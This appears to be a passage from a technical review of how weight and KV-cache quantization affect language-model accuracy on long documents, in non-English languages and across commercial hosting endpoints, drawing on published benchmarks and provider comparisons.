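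Unlike in mathematics, accuracy losses in retrieval did not consistently grow with task difficulty. NF4 reduced accuracy most on the simplest of the three RULER tasks.

The two 8-bit versions lost an average of 0.2 and 0.8 points across the study's five benchmarks. Mekala and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to FP8 in one passage and to GPTQ in another. On RULER alone, FP8 lost slightly more. The inconsistency matters little in practice because both losses are small.

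Red Hat's *How well do quantized models handle long context tasks* reports much smaller losses for the same two Llama-3.1 models, tested at six context lengths from 4K to 128K. Averaged over all lengths and formats, the quantized copies kept 99.2% of the smaller model's accuracy and 98.6% of the larger one's. The one clear exception was INT4 weights at 128K, where the copies kept 85% and 88%.

Red Hat gives that exception little weight because the unquantized models scored below 65 at 128K. But a model can't guess the hidden code in a retrieval test, so a score of 65 could still fall a long way. Both model sizes also lost accuracy at the length where Mekala and colleagues found the largest losses.

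Averaging over short and long inputs explains only part of the disagreement. Both teams used GPTQ copies published by Neural Magic, which Red Hat has since bought. For the 8-billion-parameter model at INT4, Red Hat's figures imply an average loss of less than 5 points over the two longest inputs, compared with 21.2 points in the study by Mekala and colleagues. The choice of tasks may account for much of the remaining gap. Mekala and colleagues tested only exact retrieval, while Red Hat's average also included question answering, tracing chains of variables and collecting words from the whole text.

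Training with simulated rounding, called quantization-aware training, recovers some of the lost accuracy. *CAGE* (2025) reports average RULER scores for Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, after further training on a set of instructions and answers. Plain rounding gave 41.5, GPTQ 65.1 and the best form of quantization-aware training 73.2. The original model scored 88.3 without the further training. That training may itself have weakened the handling of long inputs, so it may account for some of the remaining 15-point gap.

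### Position encoding as a possible cause

An attention head also needs to know how far apart two tokens are. Most current models supply this through *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position m meets a key at position n, each pair adds this amount to the score:

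‖q‖‖k‖ cos((m − n)θ + φ)

Here ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before turning, and θ is how far that pair turns per token. The model uses fast-turning pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens and slow-turning pairs to distinguish distant parts of the text.

An error in θ would matter more over longer distances. If a pair turns by one radian per token and θ is wrong by one part in 100,000, the angle between tokens 128,000 positions apart is off by 1.28 radians, or 73 degrees.

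Mekala and colleagues suggest that accumulated rounding errors in RoPE might explain why accuracy losses grow with document length. They did not test this, and the research they cite concerns training in BF16, which is also the precision of their baseline. Rounding a model's weights doesn't change RoPE's θ, which is a fixed setting rather than a learned weight. Rotating a vector also doesn't enlarge an error already in it. If RoPE causes the gap between 16-bit and 4-bit copies, it must do so less directly.

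The evidence of a problem is stronger when engineers stretch RoPE to handle texts longer than those used in training. YaRN, a common method, slows the rotation of some pairs of values so that distant tokens produce angles within the range covered in training. *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (2025) found that a 16-bit model stayed stable when YaRN stretched its range eightfold, while quantized copies deteriorated much more sharply. With cruder methods, the quantized copies reached a perplexity above 100 on long texts, which is equivalent to choosing the next token from more than 100 equally likely options.

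*Q-ROAR* (2025) reports the same interaction in LLaMA-2-7B, an older model with a context window of 4,096 tokens. Within that window, quantized copies performed almost as well as the original. After YaRN stretched it to 32K or 64K, copies made with plain rounding or AWQ showed clear losses. A rescaling method designed to counter the problem reduced perplexity on long government reports by more than 10% compared with plain rounding. The extra loss under stretching has been measured, but its cause is still partly conjecture. The explanations proposed in the two studies are outliers and distortion from the stretching itself.

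Extending the context window can't explain all of the accuracy loss that Mekala and colleagues found. They used YaRN to extend the Qwen models' window for texts above 32K tokens, but the Llama models didn't need it. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still lost almost the same amount of accuracy on RULER under NF4.

### Whole novels and the floor effect

NoCHA, the other English long-input benchmark in the same study, requires following a plot, which is harder than finding a hidden sentence. The model receives an entire book and two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. It judges each claim separately and earns credit only if it gets both right. Mekala and colleagues used 723 pairs of claims from 46 novels and three short story collections.

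Quantization appeared to do little harm here. None of the five methods showed a statistically significant difference from BF16 on inputs shorter or longer than 75,000 tokens. But the BF16 models averaged only about 30%, and flipping a coin for each claim would earn 25%. Even if quantization had destroyed everything the models understood about the books, their average score would have fallen by only about 5 points, a limit called a *floor effect*.

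A model that answers "false" to every claim on this test scores zero, so 25% is not a strict floor. All the models in the study leaned towards "false", and AWQ strengthened the tendency. A quantized copy can therefore score below 25% because it answers "false" more often, even if it understands the book as well as before.

Some combinations of model and quantization method lost a lot of accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B with 8-bit GPTQ weights fell by 11.1 points on NoCHA, with no similar drop on RULER. The standard recipe had already caused problems for this model, and the researchers had made their own copy with SmoothQuant added, which restored its accuracy. On books above 75,000 tokens, the same combination lost 13 points, and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 12 with AWQ and 14 with 4-bit GPTQ. Chance alone is unlikely to produce drops this large with hundreds of pairs, although these are the most extreme of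 25 combinations. An evaluator who knew only that 8-bit rounding lowers scores by less than a point on average would have wrongly ruled it out as the explanation for the Llama result.

Floor effects can also appear partway through a test as the text gets longer. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Velvet-14B, an Italian model with a stated context length of 128K tokens, scored 85.5% on RULER at 4K, 34.4% at 16K and 0% at 32K. Comparing a quantized copy with the original at 32K would show no loss because the original already scores 0%, but the same comparison at 4K could be informative.

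Unquantized models can lose accuracy as inputs get longer, even when they find the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), one small model solved 96% of problems that involved adding up variables, but its accuracy fell by 85 points when the researchers lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens. A low score on long documents is therefore evidence of quantization only if the reference deployment does better at the same length. Even then, the evaluator needs to check that the host passed the whole document to the model, since an endpoint that truncates long inputs would produce a similar decline.

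### Newer models and FP8 attention

The models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. Tests on newer models have focused on storing the KV cache in FP8, which hosts have a strong reason to do when inputs are long. Compressing the cache further also tends to do more damage as texts grow. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, with a 4-bit cache produced by simple rounding, correctly answered 43% of questions about a 4K text and 16% at 8K, compared with 73% and 60% with a 16-bit cache. *D-Quant* (2026) found that the differences between low-bit cache methods widened as texts grew, up to 128K.

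An FP8 cache can fail for a reason unrelated to the rounding of its entries. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested storing the cache and computing attention in FP8. Accuracy on a retrieval test at 128K tokens fell from 91% in BF16 to 13%.

They traced the drop to the way NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, add up long lists of FP8 products. A head's output is a weighted sum with one term for every token in the text, and these chips keep the running total less precisely than their documentation states. Once the total is large, small additions are partly or wholly lost. For example, a counter that keeps only three digits stays at 100 no matter how many times 0.2 is added to it. The error grows with the number of tokens, so short tests would not reveal it.

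Moving partial sums into a more precise register restored accuracy to 89%. This is the clearest measured case of an arithmetic error that grows with input length, and the software and chip caused it, not the model. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips do not have the problem. If one host runs an older version of vLLM on Hopper chips, it could therefore get very different scores on long documents from another host serving the same weights with the same cache setting. The fix slows prompt processing for some models, and users can switch it off.

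With the fix in place, Kübler and colleagues compared FP8 attention with BF16 on MRCR, a benchmark in which the model must pick out one of several similar passages in a long conversation. They left the scales at a default value instead of tuning them, so the results are close to a worst case for FP8.

| Model | Longest input | Share of BF16 score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 128K | 97–98% |
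| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256K | 94–98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 million | about 100% |

Each range covers two copies of the model, one with BF16 weights and one with FP8 weights, and each figure combines the scores at all lengths. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed a clearer gap on its longest inputs, although its unquantized scores also varied erratically with length. Kimi-K2.5, which uses a different form of attention, scored slightly lower with FP8 at nearly every length. A small loss in one group of tests could be noise, but a consistent loss suggests that the default scale does not suit the model.

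The evidence is thinner for newer models with 4-bit weights. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ INT4 FP8KV*, the download page for a copy of that model, reports that the copy found the right passage in all nine attempts at 262,144 tokens. The maker had tuned the rounding on texts of the same length, which may have helped. With only nine attempts, a copy that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 7.5% chance of succeeding every time.

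None of these tests measured how 4-bit weights affect a model with *sparse attention*, in which the model selects a limited number of earlier tokens and ignores the rest. Small errors could do less harm when attention is divided among fewer tokens. But rounding might also change which tokens the model selects, and the model cannot use a relevant token it did not select.

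## Loss of accuracy in languages other than English

Most of the losses described so far were measured in English. A quantized model that keeps its English scores may still do worse in Korean or Swahili. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, testing four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. The models came from the researchers' employer, the developer Cohere.

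With 8-bit weights the losses were tiny, about 0.2% of the 16-bit score for the two larger Command models. At 4 bits, languages written in the Latin alphabet lost less than the others:

| Model | 4-bit method | Latin-script languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+, 103 billion | GPTQ, a scale for each small group | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Command R+, 103 billion | one scale per column | −0.7% | −1.9% |
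| Command R, 35 billion | GPTQ, a scale for each small group | −0.4% | −1.5% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | NF4 | −3.0% | −3.7% |

The Command figures average scores on multiple-choice questions, translation and a check that the model answers in the right language, while the Aya figures come from a different set of tests. Losses on grade-school mathematics were larger. Command R with 4-bit weights lost 2.2% of its score in English, an average of 13.1% in five other languages and 17.3% in Chinese. But Command R+ lost more in English (4.4%) than in the other languages (3.0%).

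The comparison can't separate the effect of script from that of training data. The Latin-script languages in the Command tests were German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, which all have far more text online than Arabic, Chinese or Korean. Cohere has not published its training mix, so the researchers used the size of each language in mC4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. In Command R+, that size accounted for 24% of the variation in losses between languages at 8 bits and 63% under the coarser 4-bit method. Japanese and Italian have about the same amount of text in mC4. In Command R+ under that 4-bit method, they lost almost the same share of their scores, 1.4% for Japanese and 1.2% for Italian, but in the 4-bit Command R, Japanese lost 2.3% and Italian 0.1%.

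Native speakers also compared answers from the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Command R+ on 150 demanding prompts per language. Marchisio and colleagues report a 16.0% drop in Japanese by this measure, against 1.7% on the automatic tests. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the human figure means that raters preferred the quantized answer 42% of the time, 16% less often than the 50% expected from two equally good models. With 150 prompts, 42% is only about two standard errors below 50%.

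The raters noticed damage that the benchmarks did not show, especially in French, where scores fell 0.3% on the automatic tests and 16.6% in the human ratings. The ratings did not confirm the pattern by script, since the average drop was 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean. On an easier set of prompts, the Japanese raters slightly preferred the quantized model.

Researchers have since looked at three possible causes of the uneven losses across languages. Engineers often tune the rounding on English text, most languages each make up a small part of the training data, and tokenizers split some scripts into more tokens, so rounding errors can affect more steps.

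### Retrieval in 26 languages

Mekala and colleagues ran their five Llama and Qwen models on ONERULER, a multilingual version of the RULER retrieval test. Some of the texts contain no hidden fact, and the model has to report that it is missing. They used 26 languages and three text lengths, with 50 examples for each combination of task, length and language. The results below are for the two longer lengths, 64K and 128K tokens.

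At 8 bits, the average change ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 1.3 across English, other widely used languages and languages with little text online. At 4 bits, English lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points, depending on the rounding method. Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, the four languages with the least text online, lost 4.7 points on average with AWQ and 8.4 with NF4. The other non-English languages lost 3.8 points with GPTQ and 14 with NF4.

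Most of the NF4 loss comes from Llama-3.1-70B, whose 59-point drop lowers the five-model average by almost 12 points. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is nearly the same size, gained 0.6 points under NF4. Without the Llama drop, the gap between English and other languages would be much smaller.

Mekala and colleagues found no consistent pattern by script. GPTQ at 4 bits lowered scores slightly more in languages with non-Latin scripts, while NF4 lowered them more in languages with the Latin script. The models and texts were the same, so a language's script cannot by itself determine the size of the loss. The amount of training text doesn't consistently predict the loss either. Under NF4, scores fell less in the four languages with the least text than in the widely used ones, perhaps because they were already lower and had less room to fall.

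### Small models under NF4

Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested four newer and smaller models, two from Google's Gemma 4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, in both BF16 and NF4. NF4 needs no calibration text, so English calibration could not have influenced the results. The models answered the ten-option multiple-choice questions of MMLU-ProX-Lite without writing out any reasoning. Each cell gives the BF16 score, then the NF4 score.

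| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Chinese | 39.6 → 39.5 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 44.9 → 36.4 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Japanese | 49.2 → 44.2 | 59.0 → 53.2 | 34.9 → 27.4 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
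| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Swahili had the largest average loss, 7.4 points, compared with 3.6 for English and 4.1 for Chinese. Because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, this is evidence that the cause is training data rather than script.

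The larger Gemma lost 11.4 points in Arabic, while the larger Qwen lost only 2.7. Soualhi attributes such differences between the two families to their tokenizers and training mixes. But models of one family normally share a tokenizer and much of their training data, and the losses also varied widely within each family. The smaller Gemma lost only 0.7 points in Arabic, and in Russian the smaller Qwen lost 16.1 points while the larger one gained 1.6. This suggests that much of the loss depends on the individual model.

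Several scores are below the 10% expected from guessing, which can only happen if a model often fails to give a valid option, and this failure appears in the generation logs. The Qwen models had this problem in Hindi even in BF16, so their Hindi results contain almost no information about quantization. The smaller Qwen's score in Russian also drops below 10%, so at least part of that drop comes from failing to answer in the required form, which is not evidence that the model lost knowledge.

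### Rounding tuned on English text

The sample text that guides GPTQ and AWQ is usually in English. In *Calibrating Beyond English*, Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026) varied only the language of that text. They rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits and measured perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia articles in ten languages.

| Version | English | Chinese | Swahili | Hausa | Average of ten |
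|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.3 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 8.3 | 11.1 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| GPTQ, English samples | 8.3 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 19.0 | 21.6 |
| GPTQ, samples in ten languages | 8.2 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 14.3 | 18.1 |
| AWQ, English samples | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| AWQ, samples in ten languages | 7.7 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |

With English samples, GPTQ did worse than plain rounding in Chinese, Swahili and Hausa, and no better in English. Samples from ten languages removed the problem without harming English. AWQ was much less sensitive to the choice. GPTQ depends on how a layer's inputs vary together, which differs between languages, while AWQ depends on which channels have the largest activations, and those were mostly the same in every language. (AWQ's averages are lower than the 16-bit model's, which is odd for a rounded copy, so the comparison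 between sample texts is more trustworthy than the comparison with the original.)

Calibration samples in the same language as the test text do not always give the best results. Under GPTQ, calibrating on Swahili samples alone gave a perplexity of 9.6 on Swahili text, which was worse than calibrating on English samples. Chimoto and colleagues found that the Swahili samples produced a narrower range of activations than the test texts did, so the rounding was poorly suited to extreme values.

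The choice of calibration languages had little effect on benchmark scores. On GlobalMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test, GPTQ copies averaged 48.9% when calibrated on English samples and 50.5% when calibrated on samples from 112 languages. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, both copies scored 45.5%.

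Calibration language may matter even less in a large model. In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) quantized Llama-3.3-70B to about 4, 3 and 2 bits with k-quantization, a method used for many models that people download to run at home. They used sample text in English, Norwegian or Malayalam to estimate which weights matter most, then tested the models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in English and in Norwegian. The language of the samples made no statistically significant difference, and Norwegian samples did not improve the Norwegian scores. However, both test languages use the Latin alphabet, and the models had to answer in a single token.

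Calibrating on English text can therefore increase the loss of accuracy in other languages under GPTQ. But losses also varied between languages in Soualhi's models and the Aya models, which were all rounded without any sample text.

### Three-bit models and language-specific repair

The largest differences between languages appear in small models at 3 bits. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used GPTQ with English samples to round the weights of two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits. The table shows how many times higher the perplexity became and how much of the increase a later correction removed.

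| Language | Qwen2.5-3B, increase | Removed | Llama-3.2-3B, increase | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35× | – | 1.39× | – |
| Spanish | 1.60× | 36% | 1.66× | 52% |
| French | 1.64× | 38% | 1.71× | 54% |
| Russian | 2.12× | 57% | 2.39× | 72% |
| Chinese | 2.39× | 71% | 2.89× | 76% |
| Hindi | 2.73× | 83% | 2.14× | 69% |
| Japanese | 3.04× | 70% | 2.79× | 73% |
| Korean | 3.49× | 75% | 3.00× | 77% |
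| Arabic | 4.37× | 79% | 3.65× | 80% |

English accuracy also fell sharply on GlobalMMLU. Quantizing the Qwen model to 3 bits lowered its score from 64.7% to 41.8% in English, from 52.1% to 30.7% in Japanese and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean, a loss of 21 to 23 points in each language. Because guessing earns 25% on this test, the model kept 42% of its advantage over guessing in English, but only 21% in Japanese and 12% in Korean.

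The correction adds a small term to the output of each rounded layer:

ŷ = Wx + ½ABx

Here x is the layer's input, W is the rounded weight matrix, and A and B are thin matrices trained on 256 samples of text in one language. Each language's pair adds 0.12% to the number of parameters, and the serving software switches to the right pair for each request. In the eight languages other than English, the correction recovered an average of 28% of the lost GlobalMMLU accuracy for Qwen and 17% for Llama, much less than it recovered in perplexity.

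The correction's success is weaker evidence than it seems for Thomas's conclusion that English calibration caused the damage. A single correction trained on all four languages together removed 64.6% of the increase in perplexity on average, compared with 65.4% for separate corrections. Much of the damage was therefore common to all four languages, although the single correction did worse in Arabic and better in French. Thomas also did not repeat the rounding with multilingual samples or train the same correction on the unquantized models, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on web text.

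### Rare tokens and longer sequences

*Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) describes one way scarce training data can make a model more sensitive to rounding. A model's last layer has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens that rarely appeared in training have short rows that lie close together, and rounding can make some of them identical. Pappalardo calls a token silenced if its row is identical to another's, because it can then never have the highest logit on its own.

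Rounding the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to 8 bits silenced 834 more tokens, of which 550 were Thai and 12 were in the Latin alphabet. Yet the model's score on a Thai reading test did not fall (32.1% before, 35.3% after). The tokenizer used none of the silenced tokens in Wikipedia articles in 34 languages, because it encoded the same strings with other tokens. At 8 bits, the effect therefore seems harmless on ordinary text. It doesn't occur when the last layer stays at 16 bits, as it does in common GPTQ and AWQ copies.

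Tokenizers could also contribute to the loss by making answers longer in some languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B and Cohere's Tiny Aya still need more tokens for the same content in many non-Latin scripts than in English, although the gap has narrowed since Qwen3. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,000 in another language, there are twice as many tokens that rounding could change, and the longer answer is more likely to reach the output limit.

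None of these studies measured how much of the loss comes from longer sequences. Sequence length cannot be the whole explanation, because Soualhi's models answered with a single token and still lost different amounts of accuracy in different languages. It should matter more when a model writes out long reasoning.

### When the model reasons in another language

Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they often don't reason in the language of the question. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems in eight languages, with instructions to reason in the language of each problem. On Arabic problems, OLMo-3-7B-Think reasoned in Arabic only 0.5% of the time. Its Arabic score therefore depends mostly on how well it reasons in some other language.

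Switching to another language while reasoning can raise the score considerably. The other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, solved 4.5% of the easiest Swahili problems but 35.7% of those one level harder. It wrote 90% of its reasoning in Swahili on the easiest problems and only 2% on the harder ones.

Quantization can also change the language a model reasons in. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, the distilled model's share of reasoning in Russian fell from 89% to 61%, while its accuracy on Russian problems hardly changed. OLMo's share of reasoning in Chinese rose from 11% to 44%, and its accuracy on Chinese problems fell by 4.7 points. Neither case proves that the change in language affected accuracy, but an evaluator who sees accuracy change should check whether the reasoning language changed too.

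In this study, accuracy loss was not always smaller in English than in other languages. Under GPTQ, the distilled model lost 4.4 points in English and an average of 3.2 in the other seven languages. OLMo lost 0.2 points in English and an average of 2.6 in the others.

### Expected losses at 8, 4 and 3 bits

At 8 bits, scores usually change by no more than about 2 points in any language, so competent 8-bit rounding is unlikely to explain a 10-point shortfall in Korean or Arabic. Larger losses do occur, however. Command R with 8-bit weights and activations fell from 49.8% to 47.1% on mathematics in languages other than English, while its English score stayed the same. Llama-3.1-70B with 8-bit GPTQ weights lost 11.1 points on the English novels in NoCHA.

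At 4 bits, small models commonly lose 2 to 8 points, and large models usually lose less. Losses are often, but not always, greater in other languages than in English. Some combinations of model, method and language lose much more, such as the larger Gemma in Arabic or Llama-3.1-70B under NF4, and neither the script nor the English score predicts these drops. A good English result at 4 bits therefore doesn't rule out quantization as the cause of a poor result in another language. Checking this requires running the original and the quantized copy on the same test in that language.

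At 3 bits, a small model is likely to lose much of its accuracy in every language, and in Japanese or Korean it may score close to chance. If such a model scores normally in English and very poorly only in Korean, 3-bit rounding is a poor explanation. Large models may behave differently. Llama-3.3-70B declined only slightly at 3 bits in both English and Norwegian, but Borgersen and Goodwin did not test it in a language with a non-Latin script.

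## How the same open-weight model scores on different hosted endpoints

Laboratory studies change only a model's precision, but commercial endpoints serving the same model can also differ in serving software, output limits and default settings. The lowest-scoring endpoint for a model can be a third less accurate than the best one. Most large gaps that have been traced to a cause came from something other than rounding.

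### How the Endpoint Accuracy Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index on 4 August to measure how much of a model's accuracy each endpoint preserves. The company runs three tests on every endpoint and on its own reference deployment, which uses the precision the developer recommends.

| Test | Task | Questions | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | calling software tools, sometimes several at once or over several turns | 500 | 3 |
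| HLE-250 | hard expert-written questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | reasoning across several documents, about 100,000 tokens per question | 25 | 25 (10 before version 1.1) |

Each endpoint uses its highest reasoning setting and the longest output and context it supports. The index is the average of three ratios:

index = 100% × ⅓ × (B / B₀ + H / H₀ + L / L₀)

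B, H and L are the endpoint's scores on the three tests, and B₀, H₀ and L₀ are the reference deployment's scores. For example, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on the tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference, so they had 59% of the reference's accuracy. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86%.

Artificial Analysis also gives each result a 95% confidence interval, based on how much scores vary between repeats. For one test with n repeats, the interval extends this far on either side of the average:

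t × d / √n

Here d is the standard deviation of the repeats, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that is larger with fewer repeats. If d is 1 point, the margin is 2.5 points with 3 repeats, 0.7 with 10 and 0.4 with 25. The final interval combines the uncertainty of all three tests with that of the reference. If this interval includes 100%, the endpoint counts as matching the reference.

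The interval covers variation between runs but not the choice of questions. Running 25 questions 25 times gives a precise score on those questions, but a much less certain estimate of performance on long documents in general. The subsets also contain a larger share of hard questions than the full benchmarks, so gaps in the index are probably wider than in everyday use.

Careful 4-bit rounding often lowers a large model's score by only a point or two, which may fall within the confidence interval. An endpoint whose score matches the reference could therefore still be running below native precision.

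Artificial Analysis lists precision as a likely cause of low scores on only one of the three tests, HLE-250, along with truncated answers and reduced reasoning effort. For the tool-calling test, it lists limits on tools and context, and errors in how the endpoint reads tool descriptions or formats results. For the long-document test, it lists small context windows, truncated inputs and empty responses.

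### Native precision in current models

The reference deployments also show how much native precision now varies between models:

| Model | Developer | Expert weights | Other main weights | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | MXFP4 | BF16 | BF16 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | MXFP4 | BF16 | not stated |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | MXFP4 | FP8 | FP8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | FP8 | FP8 | FP8 |
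| Muse Spark Open | Meta | BF16 | BF16 | not stated |

An endpoint labelled "FP4" may serve gpt-oss-120b at its native precision but GLM-5.3 at about half its native precision. Cache settings also matter, because an 8-bit cache matches the reference for GLM-5.3 but is less precise than the reference for gpt-oss-120b.

Hosts have the most to gain from quantizing Muse Spark Open. Its 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes in BF16, and Artificial Analysis ran it on 16 GPUs. In MXFP4, the parameters would take up about 430 gigabytes.

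### Results for models released in 4 bits

A host saves little by further quantizing a model whose weights are already mostly 4-bit. It could still compress the attention weights or the KV cache, but large differences between endpoints for such a model probably have other causes.

Scores for gpt-oss-120b differ a great deal between endpoints. The table compares Artificial Analysis' results for 11 of the endpoints from the index's launch in August 2026 with the November results in its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

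| Endpoint | August (v1.0) | November (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 101% | 104% |
| Nebius | 97% | 102% |
| SambaNova | 98% | 99% |
| DeepInfra | 97% | 98% |
| Microsoft Azure | 93% | 97% |
| Novita | 91% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 87% | 92% |
| Groq | 86% | 90% |
| Together AI | – | 81% |
| Google Vertex | 72% | 78% |
| Cloudflare | 70% | – |

The launch announcement explains the low scores without mentioning precision. Some endpoints parsed or formatted tool calls badly, some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same requested setting, and some had context windows too small for the long documents.

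Eleven of the twelve endpoints tested both times scored higher in November. So many hosts are unlikely to have improved independently. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis corrected the answers to two of the 25 long-document questions and updated the language model that grades them, which may account for part of the rise. A change of a few points between versions is therefore weak evidence that a host changed anything.

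One company can also serve the same model at two levels of accuracy. In August, DeepInfra's standard endpoint scored 97% and produced 45 tokens per second, while its "Turbo" endpoint scored 84% and produced 180. SambaNova's endpoint produced 710 tokens per second and scored 98%, so a faster endpoint isn't necessarily less accurate.

Scores for the other two models with 4-bit experts vary much less between endpoints. In November, all 11 endpoints that Artificial Analysis tested for Kimi K3 scored between 95% and 101%. In August, it found a range of 97% to 107% across nine endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepInfra's endpoint, labelled FP4, had the lowest score, and SiliconFlow's, labelled FP8, scored 104%.

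DeepSeek's own endpoint scored highest, at 107% of the reference, so the reference is not an upper limit. Part of the excess may be chance, but the developer may also run its model slightly better than an outsider following the published instructions. For Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis had to apply a fix to the serving software's tool-call parser, so an evaluator who followed the standard recipe without that fix could have produced a faulty reference.

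### Results for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The GLM models are a better test of precision because hosts serve them in both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis had index scores for 11 endpoints serving GLM-5.2. These are the five with a precision label and the lowest-scoring one without:

| Endpoint | Precision label | Share of reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | FP4 | 100% |
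| SiliconFlow | FP8 | 99% |
| Novita | FP8 | 98% |
| Parasail | NVFP4 | 98% |
| Scaleway | none | 75% |
| DeepInfra | FP4 | 73% |

Two of the three 4-bit endpoints did about as well as the 8-bit ones, so storing GLM-5.2 in 4 bits doesn't by itself reduce its accuracy by a quarter. DeepInfra may have rounded the weights less carefully, or it may have had an unrelated fault.

Output limits were the main problem Artificial Analysis reported for GLM-5.2 at launch. The endpoints with the tightest limits cut the model off while it was still reasoning and scored half the reference score or less on HLE-250. An endpoint that scored exactly half on that test and matched the reference on the others would have an index of 83%. Scaleway and DeepInfra had lower indexes, so they must have lost more than half on HLE-250 or lost accuracy on another test.

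Context window size does not explain Scaleway's score well. Its window was 262,000 tokens, well above the roughly 100,000 that the long documents need, and two other hosts with the same window scored 97%. Price did not predict accuracy either. Among endpoints with an accuracy score, DeepInfra charged the least, at $0.37 per million tokens for a typical mix of input and output, and Scaleway charged the most, at $2.52.

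Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives accuracy scores for 25 endpoints as of late November 2026. Twenty-two scored between 95% and 99%, and the other three scored 77%, 73% and 67%. The host Supernova has two endpoints, both labelled FP4, and each scored 99% of the FP8 reference.

The endpoint that scored 67% was also the most expensive, at an average of $34.52 per task in the company's general benchmark. The cheapest endpoint scored 96% and averaged $0.45 per task.

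DeepInfra's endpoint for GLM-5.3, which has no FP4 label, scored 96%, far higher than its FP4 endpoint for GLM-5.2. The 4-bit copy may have caused the lower score, but the models also differ, and DeepInfra may have changed its output limit or software.

Artificial Analysis's chart of providers for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash includes only endpoints that score at least 90%. Applying the same cutoff to GLM-5.3 would remove the three low scorers but keep any endpoint that had lost 5% to rounding.

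Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring endpoints produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Quantization usually leaves reasoning at about the same length or makes it longer (token inflation), so an output limit or a lower reasoning setting is a more likely cause of the short outputs. Quantization could still lower scores further under a tight limit.

### Serving faults that resemble lost precision

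A wrong reasoning setting can lower a score by more than careful 4-bit rounding does. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a comparison in which Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per host on the 2025 AIME. Six hosts each had a median score of 93.3%, while Azure had 80.0%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so every request ran at medium instead of high. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%.

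CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed copies of open models, had the lowest score in that comparison, 36.7%. Compression is the most likely reason, although the company had advertised that its models kept their original accuracy. Willison had a confirmed cause for Azure's score, but not for CompactifAI's.

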